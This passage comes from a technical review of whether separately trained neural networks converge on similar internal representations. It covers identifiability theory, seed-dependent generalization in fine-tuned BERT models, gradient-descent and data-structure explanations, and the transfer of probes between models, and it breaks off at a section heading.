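The comparisons so far concern how networks represent inputs. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how their internal directions affect the output. At each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations changes the final vectors and averaged this over many texts to get a matrix J. For a word with unembedding u, the vector

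v = Jᵀu

is the direction in that layer that, on average, raises the word's logit fastest. It extends the idea of an unembedding back into the hidden layers.

They computed these vectors for 23 language models from five families, which have different tokenizers and training data. They compared 1,456 words that are single tokens in every model, using a debiased version of CKA. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, average CKA rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 near the end. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002.

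The unembeddings alone scored 0.64. Some of the agreement in hidden layers comes directly from them, because a transformer's residual stream carries information past each block almost unchanged. When Murphy and Brostow kept the unembeddings but replaced the trained blocks with random ones, the late-layer score was still 0.57. The trained blocks therefore account for the rise from 0.57 to 0.78.

They then tested whether a rotation could carry a word's vector from one model to another. They fitted the rotation on 6,000 words and applied it to 300 others. Adding the rotated vector to the second model's activations changed the probabilities of many words besides the target. They compared these side effects with those of the second model's own vector for the same word. In late layers, the correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for an unrestricted linear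 map. In middle layers, it was 0.78 and 0.85. In both cases, the rotation's correlation was about 92% of the linear map's.

After the best rotation, the similarity between two models' sets of vectors was 0.77 in late layers, compared with 0.40 when the words were shuffled, so the 8% figure does not mean that the vectors match to within 8%. The comparison may also slightly favour the rotation, because a linear map between two layers with 4,096 dimensions has almost 17 million entries, which 6,000 words can determine only roughly. With more words, the linear map's advantage might grow.

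Murphy and Brostow tested 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes without seeing any text. They used the names of some classes to fit a rotation between each classifier and each language model, then tested the rotation on other classes. In all 437 pairs, rotating a vector from either model into the other's space raised the score of the intended class or word.

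The effect was much weaker than between language models. A language model's vector raised the intended class's logit by 3.1 relative to the other classes, while the classifier's own vector raised it by 13.5. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes. The intended class gained more than any of them in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that vision and language models agree mainly on broad categories.

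The classifiers' labels may also explain some of the agreement. ImageNet's classes are categories with English names, so training teaches the classifiers to divide images in a way that resembles a language model's vocabulary. DINOv2 learned without such labels, and its output directions did not align with those of language models, even after the researchers attached a linear classifier to it.

### Why is the map nearly a rotation?

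Identifiability theory allows any invertible linear map between next-token predictors, however much it stretches some directions. The maps that Murphy and Brostow found are much closer to rotations. Adjusting the rotation for each model's own pattern of variances raised the late-layer correlation from 0.72 to 0.77, close to the linear map's 0.78. So the models differ by only a modest amount of stretching.

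Normalization is part of the explanation. The weights of a normalized transformer can compensate for a rotation of its residual stream but not for a stretch, so the angles within each network are not arbitrary, as Murphy and Brostow point out. But this does not explain why two networks with different predictions have similar angles. In a small image classifier, replacing normalization with another operation did not make the rotation any worse relative to the linear map.

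Two sets of vectors are related by a rotation or reflection exactly when their inner products match. So explaining why a rotation works means explaining why separately trained models agree on which words have similar effects and how similar those effects are. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the models recover the same relations among concepts because they learn from the same world, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims, but they do not test this.

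The co-occurrence argument of Huh and colleagues would provide a mechanism, since it predicts equal inner products, but it assumes contrastive training and lossless observations. Equal output distributions cannot fully explain the similarity, because these models' distributions differ, and even equal distributions would allow one model's representations to be a stretched version of another's. Something in the data, the architecture or the training process must therefore make the models agree more closely than the theorem requires. Researchers could test the role of the data by training normalized language models on texts in which words co-occur in different patterns. If a rotation still mapped one model's representations onto another's just as well, shared co-occurrence statistics would not be the reason for the similarity.

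## If representations converge, why do different seeds generalize differently?

Two networks that differ only in their seed often get the same score on ordinary test data but behave very differently on unusual inputs. This seems hard to reconcile with a shared representation, because if the networks represented every input alike, up to a linear map, we would expect them to succeed and fail on the same unusual cases.

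### The evidence from 2019 to 2022

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times, training it further on the MNLI dataset to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples.

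All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose common shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence entails any other sentence made from the same words. This gives the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, while guessing would give 50%. The seed mattered little on a similar test with passive sentences, where even the best model got only 4% right.

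Some variation between runs is noise from using a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this noise from real differences by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. For the smaller BERT, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points, but only about 0.21 with this noise removed. For the larger BERT, it was 2.24 points, and 2.08 with the noise removed. A range from 0% to 66% is far too wide to be noise of this kind.

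Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that McCoy's 100 models fall into groups. They mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured each mixture's loss on MNLI. The loss stayed low when both models did well on HANS or both did badly, but rose when one did well and the other badly. The smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered set of words, while the larger group took account of syntax but had its own shortcuts. Models for detecting paraphrases and for judging grammar also fell into groups with different strategies. The MNLI groups also differed in their accuracy on ordinary data, so such data provide some evidence about which strategy a model uses.

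The problem extends beyond language. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. They found that the models' weaknesses changed with the seed. A shortcut rewarded by the training data would not by itself explain this, because it should give every run the same weakness.

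Fifty separately trained copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. Ten models that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina also varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on ordinary test images. The evidence was weaker for a skin-disease classifier, because chance could explain most of the variation within skin types.

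D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate at identifying whom a pronoun refers to. But they differed in how strongly their associations between gender and profession correlated with US employment statistics, from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so fine-tuning had not erased the effect of the pretraining seed.

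### Equal scores without equal predictions

The theorem assumes that two models assign the same probabilities, and these models did not, even on ordinary data. On average, two of McCoy's models gave the same label to 93.1% of MNLI examples. Two ResNet-50 models disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, although their accuracies were almost identical. They disagreed on 51% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

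Language models trained from scratch show the same pattern. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to the original one for each of five small Pythia models (14 million to 410 million parameters), making ten seeds per size. Benchmark accuracy was consistent across the seeds of each size, except for two runs of the largest model in which the loss suddenly jumped during training. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, also did about equally well on every seed, though the researchers fitted separate probes to each model.

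The models agreed only moderately on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 would mean two models chose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) used five of these seeds to measure the KL divergence between models throughout training. After a short initial period, the models quickly became more alike as they learned how common each token is. Between about step 256 and step 2,000, they moved apart as they began to use context, even though their loss kept falling. They then slowly became more alike again, and larger models did so faster. The smallest models ended about as far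 apart as they had started.

Convergence also depended on the token being predicted. The models agreed well if the next token was common or a function word such as "the". If it was rare, they were further apart at the end of training than at the start, when all of them gave every token roughly the same probability. Premise 1, that good models approach the same distribution, describes the limit of perfect training. Before that limit, two models can both improve while becoming less alike. For the small Pythia models, the premise holds better for common tokens than for rare ones.

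Evidence from larger models is mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between seeds of models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the data order was the same, though perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was relatively stable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three baseline models with 3 billion parameters had average benchmark scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5, and their scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. For models with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation in loss across seeds of only about 0.008. Both the loss and an average over many tasks can hide differences on particular tasks.

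### What the theorem allows

The theorem's proof treats each input separately. If two models give the same probabilities for an input x, their embeddings of x satisfy f′(x) = A f(x). If the models agree on the training inputs, this relation therefore holds for those inputs, but it need not hold for any others.

A simplified version of the MNLI task shows how the map can fail. For each pair of sentences, let u be 1 if the first entails the second and −1 if it does not, and let v be 1 if the second uses only words from the first and −1 otherwise. In the training data, u and v are always equal. Model 1 has the one-dimensional embedding f = u, with unembeddings 2 for "entails" and 0 for "does not entail". Model 2 has the embedding f′ = 2v, with unembeddings 1 and 0.

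| Input | u | v | f | f′ | "Entails" in Model 1 | "Entails" in Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Training pair | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 12% | 12% |
| Doctor and lawyer exchanged | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 12% | 88% |

On the training pairs, f′ is always 2f. If the same map held for the new pair, Model 2's embedding would be −2, but it is 2. No amount of such training data can distinguish the two models, yet they make opposite predictions for the new pair.

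Each model uses the same unembeddings for all inputs. So if two models agree on the training inputs and the diversity condition holds there, the map A relates their last-layer representations of a new input exactly when they give it the same probabilities. Seeds that generalize differently are therefore consistent with the theorem. If two models agreed perfectly on MNLI but disagreed on HANS, the theorem would imply that their last layers match up to A on MNLI but not on HANS.

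The theorem would guarantee little about McCoy's models in any case, because MNLI has only three labels. Even if two models made identical predictions, the theorem would guarantee a match between their representations in at most two of the 768 dimensions of BERT's last layer.

The objection is stronger against broad claims of universality, because researchers usually measure similarity on ordinary data. Models that score high on that data could still represent rare inputs differently, and those inputs may matter most in a safety check.

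### Behaviour that the loss does not determine

Reizinger and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper, *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, that language models with equal or nearly equal test loss can differ in important ways, partly because some prompts never occur in the training distribution.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules: the numbers match, and no a follows a b. The prompt "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so the loss does not depend on how a model continues it. A model can still obey the first rule by adding two b's. Averaged over 20 seeds, the trained models obeyed the first rule on 43.7% of such prompts. The researchers also trained models with an additional loss that taught them either to follow the first rule on these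 prompts or to violate it. All the models reached the same test loss, but they followed the first rule at very different rates.

Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias because the loss did not reward it. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

A similar problem arises with prompts that are possible but very unlikely. Reizinger and colleagues start from a distribution capable of in-context learning, which means it can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They then change its most likely answer, but only on certain long prompts made of such examples. Longer prompts are less probable, so the KL divergence between the original and altered distributions approaches zero as these prompts grow, even though the altered one gets the task wrong. Like the earlier construction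 with a tiny KL divergence and unrelated embeddings, this proves that such a model exists but not that training would find it.

Two models can compute the same function with different weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so it may lead the models to different functions. Two pretrained models that are linearly equivalent may therefore stop being so after fine-tuning, even if both receive the same data in the same order.

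### Where does the difference lie?

When two models treat an unusual input differently, the difference may come from any of three sources. In the table, "output head" means the final layer, which contains the unembeddings.

| What differs | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the representation of unusual inputs | The embeddings are u and 2v, as above | Fit a linear map on ordinary inputs and check it on unusual ones |
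| Only the output head | Both embeddings are (u, v), but one head uses u and the other uses v | Train new heads on inputs where u and v differ |
| The representation of ordinary inputs too | One model also records a property that its current task does not need but a later task does | Compare or exchange representations on ordinary inputs |

If the models agree exactly on the training inputs and the diversity condition holds there, the output head cannot be the only difference, because the theorem implies that the unembeddings match too. The (u, v) example is possible because u and v are equal throughout training, so the training embeddings lie on a line and do not span the plane.

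McCoy et al. and D'Amour et al. observed only outputs, so their results fit all three explanations. Juneja et al. compared weights, which does not distinguish between the explanations either.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared the ten best and ten worst of McCoy's models on the word-overlap part of HANS. They used stitching, which joins the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, and measured the combined model's accuracy on MNLI. Joining two models in the first three-quarters of the network barely lowered accuracy. Beyond that point, joining a good model to a bad one lowered accuracy considerably, but joining two from the same group did not.

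If only the output heads differed, these combinations would have worked at every layer. The late layers must therefore represent even ordinary sentences differently, at least in their coordinates. But Brown and colleagues joined the BERT models directly, without fitting a linear map between them, so the loss of accuracy could have come merely from a change of coordinates that the theorem allows. The success within groups makes this less likely, because it shows that fine-tuning does not usually scramble the coordinates. Fitting a linear map on MNLI and testing it on HANS would settle whether the difference is only one of coordinates, and this can be done because McCoy and colleagues have released all 100 models.

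Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, went further by changing the representations directly. They pretrained 278 small transformers, differing only in their seed, on statements about distances and other geometric relations among 5,175 cities. The statements identified each city only by a code, so the models had to infer the map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned the models to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world, while the test mixed cities from the two regions.

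The pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50% (chance was 6%). Most models did well on new examples of the kind they had been fine-tuned on, whether or not they did well on the mixed test. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned with ten seeds, the pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance.

Yang and Park then used two methods to train two poor models to copy a good one. The first pulled the activations of the fifth of six layers towards the good model's, before and during fine-tuning. The second trained the poor models to match the good model's next-token probabilities.

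| | First poor model | Second poor model |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the good model, before and after copying its outputs | 0.060 → 0.026 | 0.095 → 0.021 |
| Mixed-test accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 7.5% |
| After copying the outputs | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| After copying the representation | 28.0% | 27.1% |

Pulling the activations towards a poor model's own pretrained ones did not produce the same gain, so restraining the changes during fine-tuning was not enough. Here the difference between seeds lay at least partly in the hidden representation, and bringing the outputs closer did not remove it. This counts against extending the explanation to hidden layers, but it does not contradict the basic theorem, because the theorem does not cover this layer and the outputs still differed slightly. Yang and Park copied the activations number by number, so a linearly equivalent representation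 might have worked as well. They also could not identify which property of the good representation produced the gain.

Yang and Park repeated part of the experiment with the ten seeds of Pythia-160M. The models learned which city each invented person lived in and which country each city belonged to. They were then asked which country a person lived in, for people whose country they had never been shown. The worst seed got 22% right after ordinary fine-tuning and 26% when its tenth-layer activations were pulled towards their own earlier values. Pulling them towards a strong seed's activations instead raised accuracy to 40%, but doing the same at the second layer brought no additional benefit. Copying the strong seed's outputs made the two models agree on more than 90% of next tokens, but accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

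## What else could make networks converge?

Identifiability theory describes what optimal solutions have in common, but it does not explain why training reaches one of them rather than another. Equal predictions don't determine which linear map relates two networks' last layers. They constrain hidden layers even less, because the next layer can undo a matrix applied to a hidden layer's output. Yet the maps that researchers find between language models are close to rotations, and hidden layers are often similar too. Some explanations of this extra similarity complete the theory, either by supplying a premise it needs or by showing how training narrows the remaining possibilities. Others compete with the theory, because the causes they propose would make networks similar even if their predictions differed.

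### How gradient descent could choose among solutions

Most networks learn by some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the training program uses a small batch of examples to compute the gradient (the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest), then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) shows how these steps can favour some optimal solutions over others. It explains a theorem from *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025).

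The theorem is about a network without nonlinearities:

f(x) = M_out W_D ⋯ W₁ M_in x.

Training adjusts the matrices W₁ to W_D, while M_in and M_out are fixed, invertible matrices that stand for the rest of a larger network. The labels are a linear function of the input plus random noise. Two networks may also receive the same inputs through different invertible transformations, a crude model of two modalities. Inserting a matrix and its inverse between two layers turns one optimal solution into another, so almost all optimal solutions have hidden layers that differ by more than a rotation and uniform scaling.

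SGD does not treat these solutions alike, because its steps have a finite size. To a first approximation, and up to a constant factor, it minimizes

average loss + η × average squared length of the gradient,

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. Noise in the labels gives individual examples a nonzero gradient even at the optimum, so the second term still distinguishes between solutions with the same loss.

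Multiplying one layer by a number s and dividing the next by s leaves the output unchanged, but it divides the first layer's gradient by s and multiplies the next layer's by s. If the squared gradients were originally a and b, their sum becomes a/s² + bs², which is lowest when the two terms are equal. Ziyin and Chuang apply the same argument with a matrix in place of s, and minimizing the sum then determines the matrix up to rotations and reflections.

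For example, suppose the labels are noisy copies of two independent variables, x₁ and x₂, with equal variance and equal noise. One two-layer network receives (x₁, x₂) as input and another receives (4x₁, x₂). With the gradient penalty, the first network learns the hidden representation (x₁, x₂). The second learns (1.71x₁, 1.71x₂), which removes the uneven scaling of its inputs. Both representations are determined only up to a rotation or reflection.

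Under the theorem, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other at the minimum of this objective, up to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling. The networks can differ in depth, starting weights and fixed matrices, and also in width, as long as both are wide enough for the task. Ziyin and colleagues trained pairs of six-layer networks on differently transformed MNIST digits and found that every pair of layers aligned, both in linear networks and in networks with a smooth nonlinearity.

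Ziyin and Chuang also list conditions that break the perfect match:

- Training uses weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which balances the sizes of the layers' weights instead of their gradients.
- The steps are infinitely small. The gradient penalty then disappears, and the hidden layers continue to depend on the starting weights.
- The two networks learn differently transformed labels. Ziyin and Chuang describe this as a prediction that nobody has yet confirmed by experiment.
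- Training stops at a saddle point, where a network has learned only part of the relationship between inputs and labels.
- Each network's data contain features that the other's lack, and the labels depend on them.
- The loss curves so sharply around the aligned solution that SGD becomes unstable before reaching it.
- The errors that remain after training depend on the input, a case they add in a footnote.

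Language models usually violate at least two of these conditions. Developers commonly train them with weight decay, and the uncertainty about the next token varies from text to text. Many developers also use the optimizer Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. Ziyin and colleagues note that this would also break the rotational symmetry. Even in the linear model, the theorem identifies the minimum of an approximate objective but does not prove that SGD reaches it. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* says the gradient penalty appears weaker than training's tendency to avoid regions where the loss curves sharply.

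Bangachev and colleagues object that the linear model is too simple, because a network whose layers all match up to rotation and scaling is equivalent to one with a single layer. The layers of real networks do not all match this way. Kornblith and colleagues could almost always identify the corresponding layer of a retrained image network with linear CKA, which would have been impossible if all the layers had matched equally well.

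This account complements identifiability theory. It assumes that networks already compute the same function and shows that training can, at least in principle, remove differences that could remain in their representations.

### What weight decay selects

With weight decay instead of the gradient penalty, the two networks in the example have the hidden representations (x₁, x₂) and (2x₁, x₂). Rotation and uniform scaling can't turn one into the other. But two runs that both received (4x₁, x₂) would agree up to a rotation or reflection, whatever their seeds. This fits Braun and colleagues' result that the data determine the hidden similarity matrix if a two-layer linear network minimizes the size of all its weights. So weight decay can prevent a match between networks that see different versions of the data and still help explain why retrained copies are similar.

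The training objective may also explain the geometry of a classifier's last layer. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes an effect called neural collapse. By the end of training, the embeddings of each class gather tightly around their average, and the class averages are equally far from one another. Theorists have derived this arrangement from cross-entropy with a small amount of weight decay.

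Two ten-class classifiers that reach neural collapse have the same geometry up to rotation and scaling, whereas equal predictions alone would allow their representations to differ by any invertible map in nine dimensions. Neural collapse also leaves almost no variation in the last layer's other dimensions, which the theorem does not constrain. GPT-2 cannot form the same arrangement, because 50,257 equally spaced points need 50,256 dimensions, more than its last layer has.

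### Capacity, task variety and simplicity

Huh and colleagues proposed three pressures towards convergence when they introduced the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

The first possible cause is capacity. If a best representation exists, a larger model is more likely to be able to express it, so two large models should both end up close to it. This mostly supports premise 1, that good models approach the same distribution. The argument still needs identifiability theory, because every representation in an equivalence class can give the best possible predictions. Larger models that predict better without their representations becoming more alike would be evidence against this explanation.

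The calibration study by Gröger and colleagues provides some evidence of this kind. After they corrected for chance, most of the upward trend in CKA, a global measure, disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbours, a local measure, survived. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that such measures differ in whether they depend on the geometry of the representation, as well as in scale. The loss of most of the CKA trend therefore need not mean that models agree only at small scales.

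Width can also make networks alike, even when there is no best representation to approach. The inner product between two inputs' representations, divided by the number of neurons, is an average over neurons. If the neurons in two networks behave like random draws from the same distribution, the law of large numbers makes the networks' averages approach the same value as width increases. Making the networks a hundred times wider makes the typical random difference ten times smaller. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* gives this explanation for networks with random features. Applying it to trained networks requires assuming that training gives their weights the same distribution. Under that assumption, it competes with identifiability theory as an explanation, because it does not require the networks to make equal predictions.

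The second pressure is task variety. Fewer representations support many tasks than support a few, so networks that learn many tasks have fewer ways to differ. This fits well with the diversity condition, since predictions over more classes can determine more dimensions of the last layer. But even with extra tasks, networks can still differ in how they stretch those dimensions.

Testing this pressure requires varying the tasks while keeping the examples fixed. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) does this by giving the same examples different labels, so that two models can share data without sharing tasks. If models that shared more tasks were no more alike, that would count against this pressure. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for a single narrow purpose might not converge, because a shortcut could work better for them than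 a general representation.

The third pressure is simplicity. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks tend toward simple fits to the data, even when more complicated ones are possible, and that larger networks do so more strongly. This could explain agreement in hidden layers and on unusual inputs, which the training loss constrains only weakly. But a bias toward simplicity leads to convergence only if one solution is simpler than the rest. In modular addition, a network can use any of several equally simple circles, and networks trained from different seeds use different ones. McCoy's fine-tuned BERT models also learned different strategies.

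Ziyin and Chuang say their mechanism is none of the three pressures, because all the optimal solutions in their model compute the same function, with the same capacity, for a single task. This is true if simplicity is a property of the function. But Huh and colleagues count weight decay as a source of simplicity bias, and weight decay is a preference among weights, as is a preference for small gradients. The two accounts do disagree about the effect of weight decay when networks see different versions of the data. Huh and colleagues expect it to encourage convergence, while in the linear model it prevents a perfect match.

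### Structure in the data

The data could also determine the geometry of a representation directly. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied why language models arrange the months of the year in a circle. They found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. They proved that this symmetry produces the circle in simple word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from how often words appear near each other.

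For example, suppose the co-occurrence score for the four seasons is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Subtracting the average, which is 1, leaves 1, 0 and −1. These are the inner products between four points spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A model that learns vectors with these inner products must therefore place the seasons on a circle, and two such models can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

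For longer cycles and for sequences such as historical years, the theory also predicts smaller ripples on top of the main shape. These predictions matched word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models. The months still formed a circle even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year, which still indicate where each month belongs.

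Unlike equal predictions, this account gives a reason for rotations. It also allows models with different output distributions to have similar representations if their training texts have similar co-occurrence statistics. But the proofs apply to word embedding models, and the match with large language models is an empirical finding.

Bangachev and colleagues raise further doubts about explanations based on co-occurrence, including that of Huh and colleagues. Co-occurrence statistics may differ between datasets and modalities. A complete table of co-occurrences between billions of items may be too complex to fit into representations with a few thousand dimensions. The theory of Karkada and colleagues partly avoids the second problem because its model learns only the strongest patterns in the table.

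Bangachev and colleagues trace alignment to the attributes that objects share, and part of the remaining disagreement to limited data. In their tests on common English words, disagreement between models was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as sampling error usually is. The trend remained when they compared only words that were single tokens in every model, or only words of one part of speech.

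In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that shared data are not enough to make networks converge. They studied the vectors that language models learn for the numbers 0 to 999. In every model they examined, these vectors had patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Even the counts of how often each number occurs in the training text had the same periods. They then trained three networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens and tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder from its vector. The table gives the probe's accuracy as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance.

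| Network | Remainder after dividing by 2 | Remainder after dividing by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Chance | Chance |

The periodic pattern was stronger in the LSTM than in the transformer, but other variation among numbers with the same remainder obscured it. Since any invertible linear map preserves what a linear probe can read, the LSTM's vectors cannot be linearly equivalent to the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, made the LSTM's vectors readable by a linear probe. The choice of optimizer also affected the probe results.

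The data mattered too. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random in proportion to its overall frequency, the transformer kept its periodic pattern, but the probes did no better than chance. So the frequencies alone are enough to produce the pattern, while probes can read the remainder only if the data also contain information about context and the network and optimizer can use it.

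### More data leave fewer plausible functions

*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* gives a Bayesian account of convergence. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of a model's weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. If one function's average loss is 0.01 higher than another's, the odds of the worse function relative to the better one fall by a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 examples. With enough data, nearly all the probability goes to the settings that best approximate the true distribution. Two flexible enough models must therefore learn the same function, and the paper concludes that their representations align.

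The first part of this argument repeats premise 1. The step from the same function to aligned representations still needs identifiability theory, because data cannot change a learner's initial preference between two weight settings that give identical predictions. Bayesian concentration therefore supports the theory but does not replace it. The argument also may not apply to SGD, which returns a single setting of the weights and need not behave like a Bayesian learner.

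The paper also proves a "disunion theorem": models with different abilities to approximate the data learn distinct representations, and the separation grows exponentially with the amount of data. This limits premise 1 for models of different sizes. If the smaller model cannot express the larger one's distribution, more data will not make their distributions equal.

Two models trained on finite data are only nearly equal, so this argument has the same problem as premise 3. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) studies a version of that problem for transducers, which are systems that take an action, update a hidden state and produce an output at random. In the paper, two transducers behave alike if they give similar probabilities to every sequence of outputs.

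Whether transducers that behave almost identically must also have similar internal states depends on their type. In a linear transducer, the state is a vector and each step applies a linear map. If two linear transducers of the smallest possible size behave almost exactly like a third, both can be mapped approximately onto it, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. A similar result holds, under some conditions, for transducers in which the last state, action and output determine the next state. For ordinary transducers, Cifuentes gives examples in which no such approximate map exists. The positive results would support convergence between neural networks if the networks' hidden layers contained these minimal structures. Experiments have found partial evidence of the second type in networks, but none of the linear type.

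### Shared recipes

Networks might also learn similar representations because people build them in similar ways. Many language models learn from overlapping web text, use the transformer architecture and split text into similar tokens. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences could contribute to convergence, since many researchers want systems that reason like humans and choose designs that suit the available hardware.

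Distillation is the most direct shared cause, because a student network learns to copy its teacher's outputs. Networks can also inherit similar weights, as the BERT-based text embedding models that Jha and colleagues compared probably did.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) argues that architecture accounts for a substantial part of the similarity. In its comparison of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, networks with random weights were more similar to one another than trained ones were, so training cannot have created all the similarity. But raw scores between random networks can be misleading, since Gröger and colleagues found cases in which raw CKA was high and calibrated CKA was zero.

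*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that convergence depends on architecture. Words on related topics clustered together in three of the four models it tested, but true synonyms did in only one. Words occurring together in the training text would explain this pattern more easily than models representing meaning in the same way, though the paper leaves the question open.

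Models may converge because they were built and trained in similar ways, rather than because they represent the same reality. Whether identifiability theory helps explain the convergence then depends on what the models share. Overlapping data and distillation can make output distributions similar, which the theory requires. A shared architecture can make hidden layers similar even when the outputs differ, in which case the theory doesn't explain the similarity.

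### What the accounts predict

The table summarizes what each account leads us to expect. Some entries go beyond what its proponents have claimed.

| Account | Last layer | Hidden layers | Wider networks | Mismatched data | Rotation or general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Match if outputs are equal | No prediction from the basic theorem | More alike if outputs become closer | No guaranteed match | General linear map |
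| Gradient penalty | Match | Every layer matches every other | No change once wide enough | Match if the inputs are invertible versions of each other | Rotation and scaling |
| Averaging over neurons | Match if weights have the same distribution | The same | More alike | Depends on how the data change the weights | Rotation |
| Capacity, task variety and simplicity | More alike with scale and more tasks | More alike if one solution is simplest | More alike | Match if the tasks are broad enough | Not specified |
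| Data structure | Similar geometry for similar statistics | The same | More alike until the main patterns fit | Match only where the statistics agree | Rotation for co-occurrence accounts |
| Bayesian concentration | Match with enough data, given identifiability | No prediction without another theorem | More alike if both can fit the data | Different functions | General linear map |
| Shared recipes | More alike with more overlap | The same | No specific prediction | Less alike | Not specified |

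Some of these predictions already conflict with the evidence. Equal outputs cannot fully explain why language models with different outputs have representations that are nearly rotations of each other. The gradient penalty cannot be the only influence on hidden layers, because layers at different depths are easy to tell apart. Fu's LSTM shows that shared data is not sufficient. Ziyin and Chuang also cite experiments in which models trained on completely unrelated data did not align, so the data seem to need something in common.

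Varying network width gives a less decisive test. When Kornblith and colleagues widened their networks, early layers were the first to become nearly identical. Identifiability theory does not explain this, but averaging over neurons could. Chance also raises CKA in wide layers, which could account for part of the effect.

The effects of structure in the data and shared training recipes are harder to separate. Bangachev and colleagues compared all 435 pairs among 30 models and found more alignment when both models were recent and when both had a lot of training data. But properties such as size, depth and modality tend to go together, so a comparison of existing models cannot isolate one cause. A controlled experiment could train networks on two sets of documents that have no text in common but the same co-occurrence statistics. If these statistics explain the similarity, networks trained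 on different sets should be about as similar as networks trained on the same set.

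## What carries over when a probe or steering direction is moved to another model?

Training a probe takes labelled examples, and finding a steering direction usually takes pairs of contrasting prompts. If networks learn similar representations, researchers could do this work once, on a small or familiar model, and convert the probe or direction for use in other models. The conversion depends on how the two models' activations correspond, regardless of the cause.

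### Two conversion rules

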